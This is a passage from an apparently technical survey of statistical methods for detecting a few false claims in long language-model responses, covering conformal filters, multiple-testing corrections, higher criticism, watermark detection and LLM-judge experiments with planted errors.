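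Deleting claims can also damage the remaining text, for example when a later step in a calculation depends on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

### What the guarantee costs in a longer response

If a fixed share of the claims is false, conformal factuality removes a larger share of the claims from longer responses. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives the best possible filter, assuming that each claim's exact chance of being true is known and that errors are independent. This filter sorts the claims from most to least certain and keeps adding claims while the product of their probabilities stays at or above the target. If every claim has a 99% chance of being true, a filter with a 90% target keeps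 only ten claims (0.99¹⁰ is 0.904), whether the response has 20 claims or 2,000. If every claim has a 99.9% chance, it keeps at most 105.

Noh and colleagues built a practical filter on this principle, using several language models to estimate the probabilities. The filter kept substantially more claims than earlier conformal methods.

A checker that separates true claims from false ones can do much better than the filter that treats all claims alike. The table gives the share of true claims a filter has to remove for a 90% chance that no false claim remains. The shares are calculated from the normal model with 1% of claims false.

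| Claims | False claims | True claims removed at a separation of 3 | True claims removed at a separation of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4% | 53% |
| 200 | 2 | 9% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 24% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 33% | 91% |

The filter has to catch every false claim, so its cutoff depends on the most convincing one, and a report with 20 false claims usually has a more convincing one than a report with two. If the number of false claims stayed at two, the filter would remove 9% or 67% of the true claims at any length. More false claims make an alarm more reliable, but catching them all means removing a larger share of the true claims. If the share of false claims also rises with length, as Zhao and colleagues found for biographies, this loss grows faster than the table shows.

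In published data, whether a response meets an any-error standard depends strongly on its length. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, divides the responses of the model Kimi K3 into four groups by number of claims. The benchmark could not confirm 3.6% to 4.6% of the claims in each group, but the share of responses with at least one such claim rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims per response to 81% in the group with the most.

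A single cutoff for all responses also protects long ones less than short ones, because the guarantee is an average over responses. Suppose half of the responses are short and contain one false claim each, and half are long and contain ten. In the normal model, a filter that meets a 90% target overall removes every false claim from 98% of the short responses but only 82% of the long ones. Cherian and colleagues' method lets the cutoff vary with features of the prompt and the response, and length could be one of them. Long responses would then meet the target too, but lose more of their text.

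### How many calibration claims each method needs

With m calibration claims, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1). A cutoff of 0.001 therefore requires at least 999 calibration claims, and the smallest-p rule requires 3,999 for a report with 200 claims.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs fewer if it can flag several claims at once. To flag j claims out of n, it needs

**m + 1 ≥ n/(q × j)**

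With a 10% limit and 200 claims, flagging a single claim requires at least 1,999 calibration claims, but flagging two requires only 999. Flagging 20 claims out of 2,000 also requires 999. The calibration set therefore doesn't have to grow with the report if the number of claims the procedure can flag grows in proportion. At these minimum sizes, every flagged claim has to look more suspicious than every calibration claim.

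Conformal factuality calibrates on whole responses instead of single claims. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 responses, and with fewer the filter has to delete everything. If each response is a report with 200 claims, people have to label at least 3,800 claims, including both the true and the false ones.

A set this small also makes the cutoff erratic. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 responses at a time, so for a 95% target the cutoff was the highest score of any unsupported claim in all 30. A single false claim with an unusually high score could have made the filter delete most of the text in every later response. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 of their 50 examples at a time and found that the share of error-free responses had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across calibration sets.

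### Claims that share their errors

Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate when all p-values in a report depend on the same calibration set, provided the claims themselves are independent.

Claims in one response are often not independent. Several may rest on the same source, and if the checker retrieves a page about the wrong person, it may give high suspicion scores to every true claim in a paragraph. The procedure would then flag them all. In a report with 200 claims, the FDR could be as high as 59% under the worst possible form of dependence, even with the limit set at 10%.

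In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli published a correction that holds under any dependence among the p-values. It divides the limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is 5.88 for 200 claims, so a 10% limit becomes 1.7%. For the invented report, the first two cutoffs fall to 0.000085 and 0.00017, below the two smallest p-values of 0.0001 and 0.0004, so the corrected procedure flags nothing. It would flag the first claim only at a limit of about 12%, and both at about 24%.

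Another approach uses e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true, so a large e-value is evidence that the claim is false. One way to calculate it is to divide the claim's suspicion score by the average score of that claim and the calibration claims together. The e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, e-BH, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest j for which the jth e-value is at least n/(q × j).

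The proof that e-BH works under any dependence is short. If the procedure flags j claims, each has an e-value e of at least n/(q × j), so 1/j is at most q × e/n. Each wrongly flagged claim adds 1/j to the share of flags that are wrong, so that share is at most q/n times the sum of the e-values of all true claims. The expected value of this sum is at most n however the claims are related, so the expected share is at most q.

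The e-values must be large, though. In a report with 200 claims and a 10% limit, flagging one claim requires an e-value of at least 2,000, and flagging two requires at least 1,000 each. If the user knew that the checker's separation was 3, the natural e-value would be the likelihood ratio, exp(3z − 4.5). The two false claims in the invented report would then have e-values of about 780 and 260, so e-BH would flag neither.

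A much simpler rule also holds under any dependence. It flags every claim with a p-value of q/n or less. This is the smallest-p rule (Bonferroni) applied to locating claims. The chance of any wrong flag is at most q, so the FDR is too. The table compares the methods at a 10% limit. The last column is calculated for two false claims in 200, with a separation of 3 and independent scores.

| Method | Valid under any dependence | Needed to flag a single claim | Flags in the invented report | False claims found |
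|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini–Hochberg | no | p ≤ 0.0005 | both false claims | 44% |
| Bonferroni | yes | p ≤ 0.0005 | both false claims | 39% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | yes | p ≤ 0.000085 | none | 24% |
| e-BH with likelihood ratios | yes | e ≥ 2,000 | none | 16% |

When a handful of claims are false, Bonferroni has only slightly less power than Benjamini–Hochberg, and it is valid however the scores depend on each other. For 200 claims, the Benjamini–Yekutieli cutoff is higher than Bonferroni's only when there are at least six claims to flag. Even with 20 false claims in 2,000, Bonferroni finds about 19% of them and Benjamini–Yekutieli about 12%. Bonferroni is the better choice for an editor who expects one or two errors and doubts that the scores are independent.

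*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) recovers some of the power that e-BH loses. It starts from a randomised version of e-BH that divides all the e-values by one random number between 0 and 1, which makes them larger without breaking the guarantee. It then uses the part of the error limit that this version leaves unused. In the paper's simulations, the two resulting procedures had more power than both e-BH and its randomised version in every setting.

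Randomisation would be awkward for an editor, because two editors with the same report and the same checker could get different lists of flagged claims. In the invented report, the simple randomised version would flag both false claims in about 26% of draws, sometimes along with true ones. It would flag only the first false claim in another 13%, and nothing in the remaining 61%.

E-values have a more practical advantage when the user wants to choose the limit after seeing the results. Zhu and Simeone's method produces a series of possible selections, each with an estimate of its share of errors, and the user can pick any of them. The method guarantees that, whichever selection the user picks, the true share divided by the estimated share is at most 1 on average. An editor with time to recheck 15 claims could ask for the 15 most suspicious and get an estimate of how many are in fact true.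 If only two of 200 claims were false, at least 13 of those 15 would be true, so the estimate would have to be high.

### When the new text differs from the calibration text

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the calibration claims or responses resemble the new ones. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee of conformal factuality failed both when the type of question changed and when the reference material contained distracting passages. They concluded that the calibration data have to match the conditions of use closely.

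The guarantee can also fail for part of the text while holding overall. When Cherian and colleagues applied Mohri and Hashimoto's filter to biographies, its error rate was higher for people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer views, who were probably also rarer in the model's training data. Their own method adjusts the cutoff to the page's popularity. It kept the error rate close to the target in every popularity group by keeping more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. Their method works only for differences that the user has anticipated and has calibration data for.

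Small differences in score between the calibration claims and a new report's true claims matter because flags depend on the extreme end of the score distribution. Suppose the new report's true claims score 0.3 standard deviations higher, perhaps because the topic is harder to search for. A true claim is then 2.8 times as likely to have a calculated p-value of 0.0005 or less. In a report of 200 true claims, the chance that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags at least one rises from at most 10% to at least 24%.

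The same shift does far more harm to a test based on the average score. It moves the average of 200 independent scores by 4.2 standard deviations, so a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate would flag more than 99% of clean reports. A test that depends on a few extreme scores is less sensitive to a small shift in all the scores, but more sensitive to a few true claims that the checker badly misjudges. A calibration set can account for such claims only if it is large enough to include some of them.

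## Sparse-signal tests already applied to machine-written text

Researchers have applied higher criticism and related tests to machine-written text to find sentences that a person added or changed, and to detect hidden watermarks. In both cases they split a long text into small pieces, compute a p-value for each piece, and test whether there are more low p-values than chance would produce. Neither task involves false claims, so the evidence for fact-checking is indirect. Much of it also comes from texts with far more than one or two altered pieces.

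### Human edits in a model's article

Kashtan and Kipnis wanted to detect a few human edits in an article written by a language model. They scored each sentence by its log-perplexity, which measures how badly a second language model predicts the sentence. For each token, the second model gives a probability based on the earlier tokens in the sentence, and the log-perplexity is the average of −log₂ of these probabilities. Sentences by the models they tested tended to have lower log-perplexity than sentences people had written in similar contexts, so a high value is a sign of editing.

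The null hypothesis for each sentence is that the language model wrote it. The p-value is the share of model-written sentences of the same length with a log-perplexity at least as high. Sentences are compared at the same length because later tokens are easier to predict, which lowers the log-perplexity of long sentences. Kashtan and Kipnis left out sentences of about ten tokens or fewer because the score did not work on them.

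In the first experiment, Kashtan and Kipnis inserted human-written sentences at random places in model-written Wikipedia introductions, news articles and scientific abstracts on the same topics. They set the alarm level so that 5% of unedited articles would exceed it. HC already had non-trivial power in articles of 50 sentences when 10% of the sentences were human. Power generally rose with the share of edited sentences and with the length of the article. This agrees with the calculation that a longer text is easier to test when the share of signals is fixed. At 10%, an article of 50 sentences has five edited sentences and an article of 200 has 20. They did not test a fixed number of edits in articles of growing length.

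The second experiment compared HC with other methods. GPT-3.5 wrote about 1,000 Wikipedia-style articles averaging about 180 sentences each, and the researchers planted sentences from the corresponding real Wikipedia articles under the matching headings. One of the other methods used only the smallest p-value. Another was a trained classifier that received an embedding of the whole article, a list of numbers summarising its content. HC had the highest accuracy in every setting and was much more accurate than the embedding classifier. Classifiers based on word frequencies did not work.

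The classifier is the closest thing in this experiment to a response-level check. Dilution would explain its poor result, since a few foreign sentences hardly change a summary of 180 sentences. But the classifier was a simple model trained on general-purpose embeddings, and a language model that reads the article sentence by sentence might do much better.

### Eighteen edited biographies

In a more realistic test, a human editor added, rephrased or removed sentences in 18 ChatGPT-written biographies of writers. Kashtan and Kipnis applied HC to the original and edited versions of each biography, using two models to measure log-perplexity. The table shows how many versions had HC results that were significant at the 5% level.

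| Model measuring log-perplexity | Edited versions flagged | Unedited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Phi-2 | 12 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

The choice of model made a large difference, even with the same statistical test. Phi-2 produced three false alarms, compared with the 0.9 expected at a 5% rate. Three or more would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the excess may be luck. The simulated alarm level may also have been too low for real sentences, which are not independent. With a level just high enough to avoid all three false alarms, the test would have caught eight edited versions instead of 12.

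With both models, every edited biography had a higher HC score than its unedited version. A fact-checker cannot make this comparison because he or she has no corrected version of the report.

These biographies had far more signals than a report with one or two false claims. Each had 51 to 80 sentences, of which 10% to 29%, or roughly 6 to 23, were edited. In all but one biography, the number of edits exceeded the square root of the number of sentences. According to the theory of sparse mixtures, sums and averages also work in that range. In the normal model with a separation of only 1, the average has about 46% power and the smallest-p rule about 21% when 12 of 61 sentences are edited. At that separation, both have 6% to 7% power when two of 200 claims are false.

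HC's success on the biographies is therefore weak evidence that it would find a few false claims. Kashtan and Kipnis did not report results for an average of the scores or for Fisher's method, which they recommend for text with substantial editing. Either might have done as well as HC here.

The biographies are also not a fair test of the smallest-p rule, which found nothing in any of them. Kashtan and Kipnis compared each sentence only with calibration sentences of the same length, which left them about 100 for most lengths. The rule needs at least 1,199 for a biography of 60 sentences. They acknowledge this problem and suggest using a larger calibration set or fitting a curve to the tail of the distribution.

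HC could raise an alarm without very low p-values because it counted many moderately low ones. But Kashtan and Kipnis used the form of HC that caps the score at each rank. Their alarm threshold was about 2.1, which this form can reach only when at least five sentences look suspicious.

### What carries over from edits to false claims

Log-perplexity is the wrong score for fact-checking. The null hypothesis is that the model wrote the sentence, so it holds even for a false sentence that the model invented, which may be just as predictable as a true one. The second step can still be used for fact-checking because it takes p-values from any source, but a checker that compares claims with evidence would have to supply them.

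The adjustment for sentence length could also be adapted to kinds of claim. A checker may rate some kinds, such as exact figures, as more suspicious even when they are true. Comparing each claim only with calibration claims of the same kind would correct for this. But it would also divide the calibration set into smaller groups, which is what disabled the smallest-p rule on the biographies.

When HC raises an alarm, it also lists the sentences with p-values up to the cutoff that gave the highest score. Kashtan and Kipnis show such a list for an article about Welsh corgis, but their power and accuracy figures are for detection only. To limit wrong flags in the list, they suggest the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but warn that it may flag nothing in a text where HC correctly raises an alarm.

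### Watermarks in partly edited text

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in a model's text so that anyone with the secret key can recognise it. Human edits remove part of the pattern, leaving a mixture of tokens with a signal and tokens without one. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) treated this as a sparse mixture problem in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*.

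They studied the Gumbel-max watermark. Before the model chooses a token, the program uses a secret key and the last few tokens to calculate a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. It then favours tokens with high numbers, without changing any token's overall probability. A verifier with the key can recalculate the number for each token in a text. These numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in human writing, but more of them are close to 1 in watermarked text. A token's p-value is 1 minus its number. This p-value is exact and needs no calibration set, an advantage no factuality checker has.

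Changing one token also disturbs the numbers for the next few tokens, because those numbers depend on it. Li and colleagues used a window of five preceding tokens in their editing experiments. If someone changes 5% of tokens at random, about 74% of tokens (0.95⁶) are intact along with their windows.

Existing detectors add up a score over all tokens. In a test with 400-token texts and a 1% false-alarm rate, their power was 87.8% on unedited texts. When the researchers replaced 5% of the tokens with synonyms, their power fell to 64.7%.

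### Why sums fall short

The theory describes how much editing a detector can withstand as the number of tokens, n, grows. Two exponents, which have nothing to do with p-values or the FDR limit, describe the difficulty:

- The share of tokens that still carry the watermark is about n^(−p). A larger p means heavier editing.
- The probability that the model picks something other than its likeliest next token is about n^(−q). A larger q means more predictable text, which leaves less room for a watermark.

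Li and colleagues proved that detection is possible in principle if q + 2p is below 1 and impossible if it is above 1. Their goodness-of-fit test succeeds whenever q + 2p is below 1 and does not require knowing either exponent. Sum-based tests succeed only if q + p is below 1/2.

A goodness-of-fit test compares the whole distribution of p-values with the even spread expected by chance. Their family of tests finds the cutoff with the most surprising excess of low p-values. It includes HC and a version based on the same likelihood ratio as Berk–Jones.

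The two boundaries follow from a short calculation. Write ε for the share of tokens with an intact watermark and Δ for the chance that the model departs from its likeliest token. Most of the evidence comes from the departures, whose p-values are mostly around Δ or lower. There are about nεΔ of them with an intact watermark. Chance alone puts about nΔ tokens below a cutoff of Δ, and that number varies by about √(nΔ). At this cutoff, the strength of the signal is

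**nεΔ/√(nΔ) = ε√(nΔ)**

which grows with n only if q + 2p is below 1. A sum over the whole text has the same signal but includes the random variation of all n tokens, so its strength is

**nεΔ/√n = εΔ√n**

which grows only if q + p is below 1/2. This is the same dilution that weakens an average over claims.

For example, take a text of 10,000 tokens with q = 0.4, so the model gives its most likely token a probability of about 97.5%. Ignoring constant factors, the goodness-of-fit test needs about 6% of the tokens to keep their watermark, while a sum-based test needs about 40%. Simulations with 10,000 tokens matched both boundaries well.

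In the watermark model, no test works if fewer than about √n of a text's n tokens keep their signal. Each token can provide only limited evidence, so a handful of tokens can never be enough in a long text. Finding false claims is different because a good checker may be almost certain that a single claim is false, and that claim is then enough to raise an alarm.

Li and colleagues also restrict their test so that extremely small p-values do not dominate it. The restriction makes the test more stable when dozens of tokens carry a signal but, like the modified version of HC, would not suit a report with two false claims.

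### How large the advantage is in practice

In experiments with language models, the advantage of goodness-of-fit tests over sum-based tests depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At a temperature of 0.1, where the text is very predictable, sum-based tests missed about 60% of 400-token watermarked texts, while the best goodness-of-fit test missed about 30%. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, the best tests of each kind did about equally well.

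Li and colleagues also measured what share of a poem's tokens someone could randomly replace, insert or delete before each test stopped detecting the watermark. The version of their test equivalent to HC tolerated the most editing in all six comparisons on one model, between 38.9% and 45.6% of tokens. The best sum-based test was 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points behind. So a large theoretical gap between two boundaries can make little difference at realistic text lengths.

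He, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, compared eight such tests on three watermarks, including Google's SynthID. The table shows the share of watermarked texts that each of three methods missed at a temperature of 0.3, averaged over three language models, with the false-alarm rate set to 1%. The sum-based figure is for the best existing rule.

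| Watermark | Tokens | Sum-based rule | Test by Li and colleagues (HC version) | Chi-squared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 200 | 18.5% | 21.0% | 18.5% |
| | 400 | 15.1% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Inverse transform | 200 | 38.7% | 51.0% | 21.8% |
| | 400 | 27.1% | 12.1% | 3.6% |
| SynthID | 200 | 58.8% | 61.6% | 36.4% |
| | 400 | 44.4% | 25.0% | 10.4% |

For all three watermarks, the HC version did worse than the best sum at 200 tokens and better at 400. A test with the best possible boundary for long texts can therefore still do worse than another test at the length someone wants to check. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024), which applies HC to another watermark, also found signs that HC's theoretical optimality emerges slowly as texts get longer.

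The chi-squared test did best in nearly all of these cases, although it is not designed for sparse signals. It divides the p-values into equal ranges and checks whether each range contains about the expected number. He and colleagues attribute part of the goodness-of-fit tests' advantage at low temperatures to repetition. Models often repeat phrases at these settings, and a repeated phrase produces the same pseudorandom numbers, so the p-values clump. When they removed the repeats, the goodness-of-fit tests became slightly less powerful and performed about as well as the sums.

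In fact-checking, repetition could make HC flag a response that has no errors. If a response makes the same true claim five times and the claim happens to look suspicious, it contributes five low p-values. A splitter that produces overlapping claims has the same effect, so a user should merge duplicate claims before applying HC. Human writing is less repetitive than these models' output was, and the tests' false-alarm rates on human text stayed between 0.4% and 1.5% in the watermark experiments.

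### Combining several scores for one answer

Another line of work applies multiple testing directly to false statements by language models, but the tests it combines are different scores for one answer. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026; first version August 2025) starts from the problem that no single hallucination score works best for every model and set of questions.

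Their detector has the model answer the same question 20 times and uses several measures of how much the answers disagree. One measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and calculates how widely they spread across the groups. Another measures how much wording the answers share. The detector computes a p-value for each score by comparing it with the scores of about 1,000 calibration questions that the model answers reliably.

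The detector combines the p-values with a rule based on the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, because scores calculated from the same 20 answers are strongly dependent. With five scores and a 10% limit, the cutoffs run from 0.0088 for the smallest p-value to 0.044 for the largest. The published rule lowers them slightly to allow for the limited calibration set. The alarm goes off if one score is very suspicious or if all five are moderately suspicious.

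Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested the detector with four models on three sets of questions. At a 10% false-alarm rate, its power was between 72% and 90%, the highest in all 12 pairings of model and question set. It beat the best single score by anywhere from almost nothing to 5.6 points. The main benefit was protection against choosing a bad score. On one set of trivia questions with Mistral-7B, the measure of shared wording had no power, while the detector, which combines several scores, had 87%.

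A plain average of the scores did nearly as well, with a mean AUROC of 87.2% across all the models and question sets, compared with 89.4% for the combination. This is unsurprising, because an unreliable answer should raise most of the scores at once, while two false claims in a long report should raise only a few.

The null hypothesis here is about the question as a whole, which counts as reliable if at least 18 of the 20 answers are close enough to a reference answer. That makes sense for short answers, but a long report has no single right or wrong version. The researchers found that scores based on grouping answers by meaning can also get worse as answers become longer, because two long answers nearly always differ somewhere.

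The method could still be useful as a first step in claim-level checking, by combining several scores for each claim into one p-value before running a second test across the claims. However, the correction increases the amount of calibration data needed. For a report of 200 claims, the smallest-p rule would need about 9,100 calibration claims with five scores per claim, instead of about 4,000 with one score, even if all five scores for a claim were more suspicious than anything in the calibration set.

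### No test yet on the claims of a response

Searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no study that applies higher criticism to claim-level factuality scores, and none that uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to flag the false claims in a response. Such work may exist elsewhere, but for now the case for using either method this way rests on theory and on results from related tasks.

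The closest studies limit the share of false claims among those that a filter keeps. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls this share the false discovery rate, although the limit applies to the claims kept, not the claims flagged. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) sets a similar limit for image descriptions. It asks the model that wrote the description whether each claim is true, and scores the claim by the probability of "Yes". It then looks for the lowest cutoff at which the average share of false claims is acceptably small in 400 labelled calibration responses.

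The method has a nominal limit of 10% but guarantees only 17%, because it tries up to 20,000 cutoffs and allows for the limited calibration data. A 17% limit is far too loose for a report in which 1% of the claims are false. Guaranteeing a 1% limit in the same way would require more than 11,500 labelled responses, even if the filter left no false claims in any of them.

An experiment on false claims could follow the design of Kashtan and Kipnis. Researchers would take long reports in which people had verified every claim, plant a known number of false claims in some, and set the alarm level using reports they had left unchanged. They could then keep the number of false claims at one or two while varying the length of the report. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes by itself, so researchers would also need to check the results against a model's own errors.

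## Experiments that alter the text or what the judge sees

Researchers who plant an error in a text know where it is, so they can change its surroundings and see whether a check still finds it. Three changes are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies. A longer response gives the judge more text to search for the error, which can be addressed by checking the response in parts. A longer source gives the judge more evidence to search through, which can be addressed by retrieving better passages. A weaker scoring formula gives the error less weight in the final score, even if the judge labels every claim correctly, so the remedy is to replace the formula.

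### One falsified fact under three scoring formulas

Wanner and colleagues applied different formulas to the same errors. GPT-4o answered 6,733 queries in a paragraph each, then rewrote every answer twice, once falsifying the most important fact and once leaving it out. In an answer about Geronimo's tribe, for example, it changed only the first "Apache" to "Sioux". GPT-4o also split the answers into claims, checked the claims against documents supplied with each query, and labelled those that were vital to the query. Some queries have a single answer, such as the number of planets, and others are open-ended, such as a request for a biography.

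| | Open-ended, unaltered | Open-ended, falsified | Single-answer, unaltered | Single-answer, falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 29.0 | 29.1 | 22.4 | 22.3 |
| Vital claims per answer | 11.3 | 11.7 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Factual precision, all claims | 83.6% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| Factual precision, vital claims | 82.7% | 75.4% | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 52.7% | 73.8% | 45.0% | 89.5% |

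For single-answer queries, the same falsified fact lowers precision by 6 points when the average covers all claims and by 24 points when it covers only the vital ones. Multiplying the shares by the counts shows that the falsified answers have about 1.3 more unsupported claims than the unaltered ones, and about 1.2 more unsupported vital claims. The number of extra errors is therefore nearly the same, but it is divided by 22 claims in the first average and by only four or five in the second. Open-ended answers have about 12 vital claims, so counting only those increases the drop much less, from 5 points to 7.

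The any-error verdict on vital claims reacts most strongly, but it also rejects 45% of the unaltered single-answer responses. Some of those contain real errors, so 45% is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. An any-error verdict on all claims would be useless here because, with 17% of 22 claims unsupported, it would reject about 99% of the unaltered answers if errors were independent. Restricting the verdict to vital claims makes it more informative, but it then misses errors in the other claims.

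Unsupported claims are also clustered in some of the unaltered answers. If errors were independent, about 75% of the single-answer responses and 88% of the open-ended ones would have an unsupported vital claim, but only 45.0% and 52.7% do. A wrong answer to the question may make several vital claims wrong at once, or the documents for some queries may cover too little.

Dilution occurs even within a single answer. In the falsified single-answer responses, the key error usually comes early, and precision over the first few claims is about 60%. It rises towards 77% as the average includes more of the later claims, which are mostly true.

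### The same error in a longer response

The experiment in *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to planting an error in a response and making the response longer. It tested reward models, which score responses so that developers can train other models on the scores. Gemini 2.5 wrote responses to 100 instructions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o then wrote a false statement that fit the surrounding text, along with a similar true statement. The researchers inserted the false statement in one copy of the response and the true one at the same place in another copy. The reward model had to give the higher score to the copy with the true statement.

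As the judge, GPT-4o did relatively well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and its accuracy generally declined as responses got longer. It was least accurate when the error was in the middle of the response. The other model, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that outputs only a score, was much less sensitive to length but did better when the error was near the end.

It is not entirely clear whether each response contained only one error. Huang and colleagues say they kept the density of insertions constant by adding one for every 1,000 tokens. But the total of 7,200 pairs exactly matches one insertion per pair, since there were 36 positions across the eight lengths, 100 instructions and two kinds of error (factual and unsafe). If longer responses did contain more errors, GPT-4o's decline would be even more striking.

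The classifier's steadiness is weak evidence that a whole-response score can detect a rare error in practice. The two copies differ in one statement, so even a tiny difference in score is enough to pick the right one. An average over claims would pass this test at any length if the shared claims received the same labels in both copies. Outside the experiment there is no second copy, so a flawed response's score has to stand out from the ordinary variation among the scores of clean responses.

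Padding is a simpler way to lengthen a response. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a correct answer of three to five sentences and one with a planted flaw, then choose again after the flawed answer was padded to twice its length. A judge got credit only if it chose correctly both before and after the padding. Most judges scored above 90% on most of the benchmark's conditions. On 245 hard pairs, which at least one judge had got wrong, the best and worst judges were 74 points apart on the padding test. Because only the flawed answer was padded, a judge could fail by preferring longer answers, even if the padding didn't hide the flaw.

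Other studies compare texts of different lengths that may also differ in other ways. *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and two older models found fewer inconsistencies in longer design documents, with a sharp drop beyond 5,000 characters. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), by contrast, human readers shown an incorrect response from a language model had an estimated 54% chance of answering correctly if the response was of medium length, 31% if it was long and 25% if it was short.

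The position of an error matters in several of these tests, though not always in the same way. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), which used financial documents, models found errors most easily near the end and least easily in the middle. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) inserts false statements into the reasoning that accompanies an answer. As the judge, GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original reasoning, 18.4% when the false statements came first, and 39.2% when they came last. Adding more false statements had no consistent effect.

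A claim-level check should avoid much of this, because the judge sees each claim separately. But the step that splits the response into claims still has to read all of it, and could miss claims in the middle. The evidence on length is also dated, since it comes from GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. It does not show how quickly a 2026 judge loses accuracy between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

### A full paper or one page

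*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a harder test that uses real errors in scientific papers. It contains 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. Seventy-six of the papers have exactly one known error, and the average paper has about 12,900 tokens of text and 17.5 images. The judge receives the whole paper and has to list every error with its location.

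The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the known errors, and 6.1% of its findings matched one of them. These rates imply that it reported about four findings per paper. Some of the unmatched findings could be genuine errors that nobody had recorded, but expert reviews of a few papers found only one such error.

Son and colleagues then gave five models only the page that contained the error, with the same instructions. They used 36 errors and left out mathematical proofs, which often rely on notation and results from other pages.

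| Model | Gain in recall (points) | Gain in precision (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5 | 4.7 |
| o3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The gains are small in absolute terms, since 13.5 percentage points on a set of 36 errors is about five errors. They show that some models could recognise an error when shown only its page but missed it in the full paper. The weakest models gained little because they seldom recognised the errors at all.

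The experiment cuts the paper to one page, which shortens both the text being checked and the evidence, because SPOT has no separate source and the judge compares the paper with itself. The researchers also knew which page contained the error. Someone checking a new paper would have to submit every page, and the judge would also report false findings on pages without errors. Recall might still improve, but precision probably would not.

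Removing input can help one model and hurt another. On 48 errors that a reader could find from the text alone, removing the figures raised GPT-4.1's recall from 0.5% to 8.4% but lowered o3's from 34.6% to 25.7%.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) compares whole-text and part-by-part judging and reports a much larger gain. The comparison used the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro with the full paper found 16 of the errors (55.2%). The part-by-part pipeline, built on the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

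The pipeline first divides the paper into segments by theme and gives the difficult ones more computation. A separate agent reviews each segment, and a final agent merges the reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to catch invented references. The improvement may come from the narrower task or from the additional computation, but not from a shorter input, because each reviewing agent still receives the full paper. The comparison does not separate the two possible causes because it lacks a single judge with the same total computation as a control.

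Jayaram and colleagues did not simply repeat the whole-paper call because that would give a person too many issues to read. If each call raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error, ten calls produce about 100 issues for one real error. They report only recall on their benchmark, so the result does not show how many false issues their pipeline raised. Among surveyed authors who had used the tool before submitting to two conferences, 56% at one and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely grounded.

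The rise from o3's 21.1% to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2% overstates the progress between models. o3's score covers all of SPOT, including duplicated images, while Gemini's covers only mathematical errors and was graded more leniently. o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors at least once in four attempts.

False findings remain common with newer models. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports on ten papers with 100 planted errors in total. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort caught 71 of the errors but made 512 findings. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 with 227 findings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42 with 203. Assuming one finding per caught error, GPT-5.5 made about 44 other findings per paper, some of which may be fair criticism. If each paper had one planted error instead of ten, and GPT-5.5 caught errors at the same rate and made as many other findings, only about one finding in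 60 would identify a planted error.

### What the judge can compare the text with

Most claims in a report cannot be checked against the rest of the report, so the judge needs a source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) changed the source while keeping the judge and its instructions the same. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from retrieved passages and that people annotated for errors. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each answer three times, and a reported error counted if it appeared in any reading.

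The last column of the table is calculated for an answer with one false claim. It assumes that the judge finds that claim at the measured rate and makes as many false complaints as it does about a clean answer.

| Source shown to the judge | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer | Share of complaints that are right, with one false claim (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
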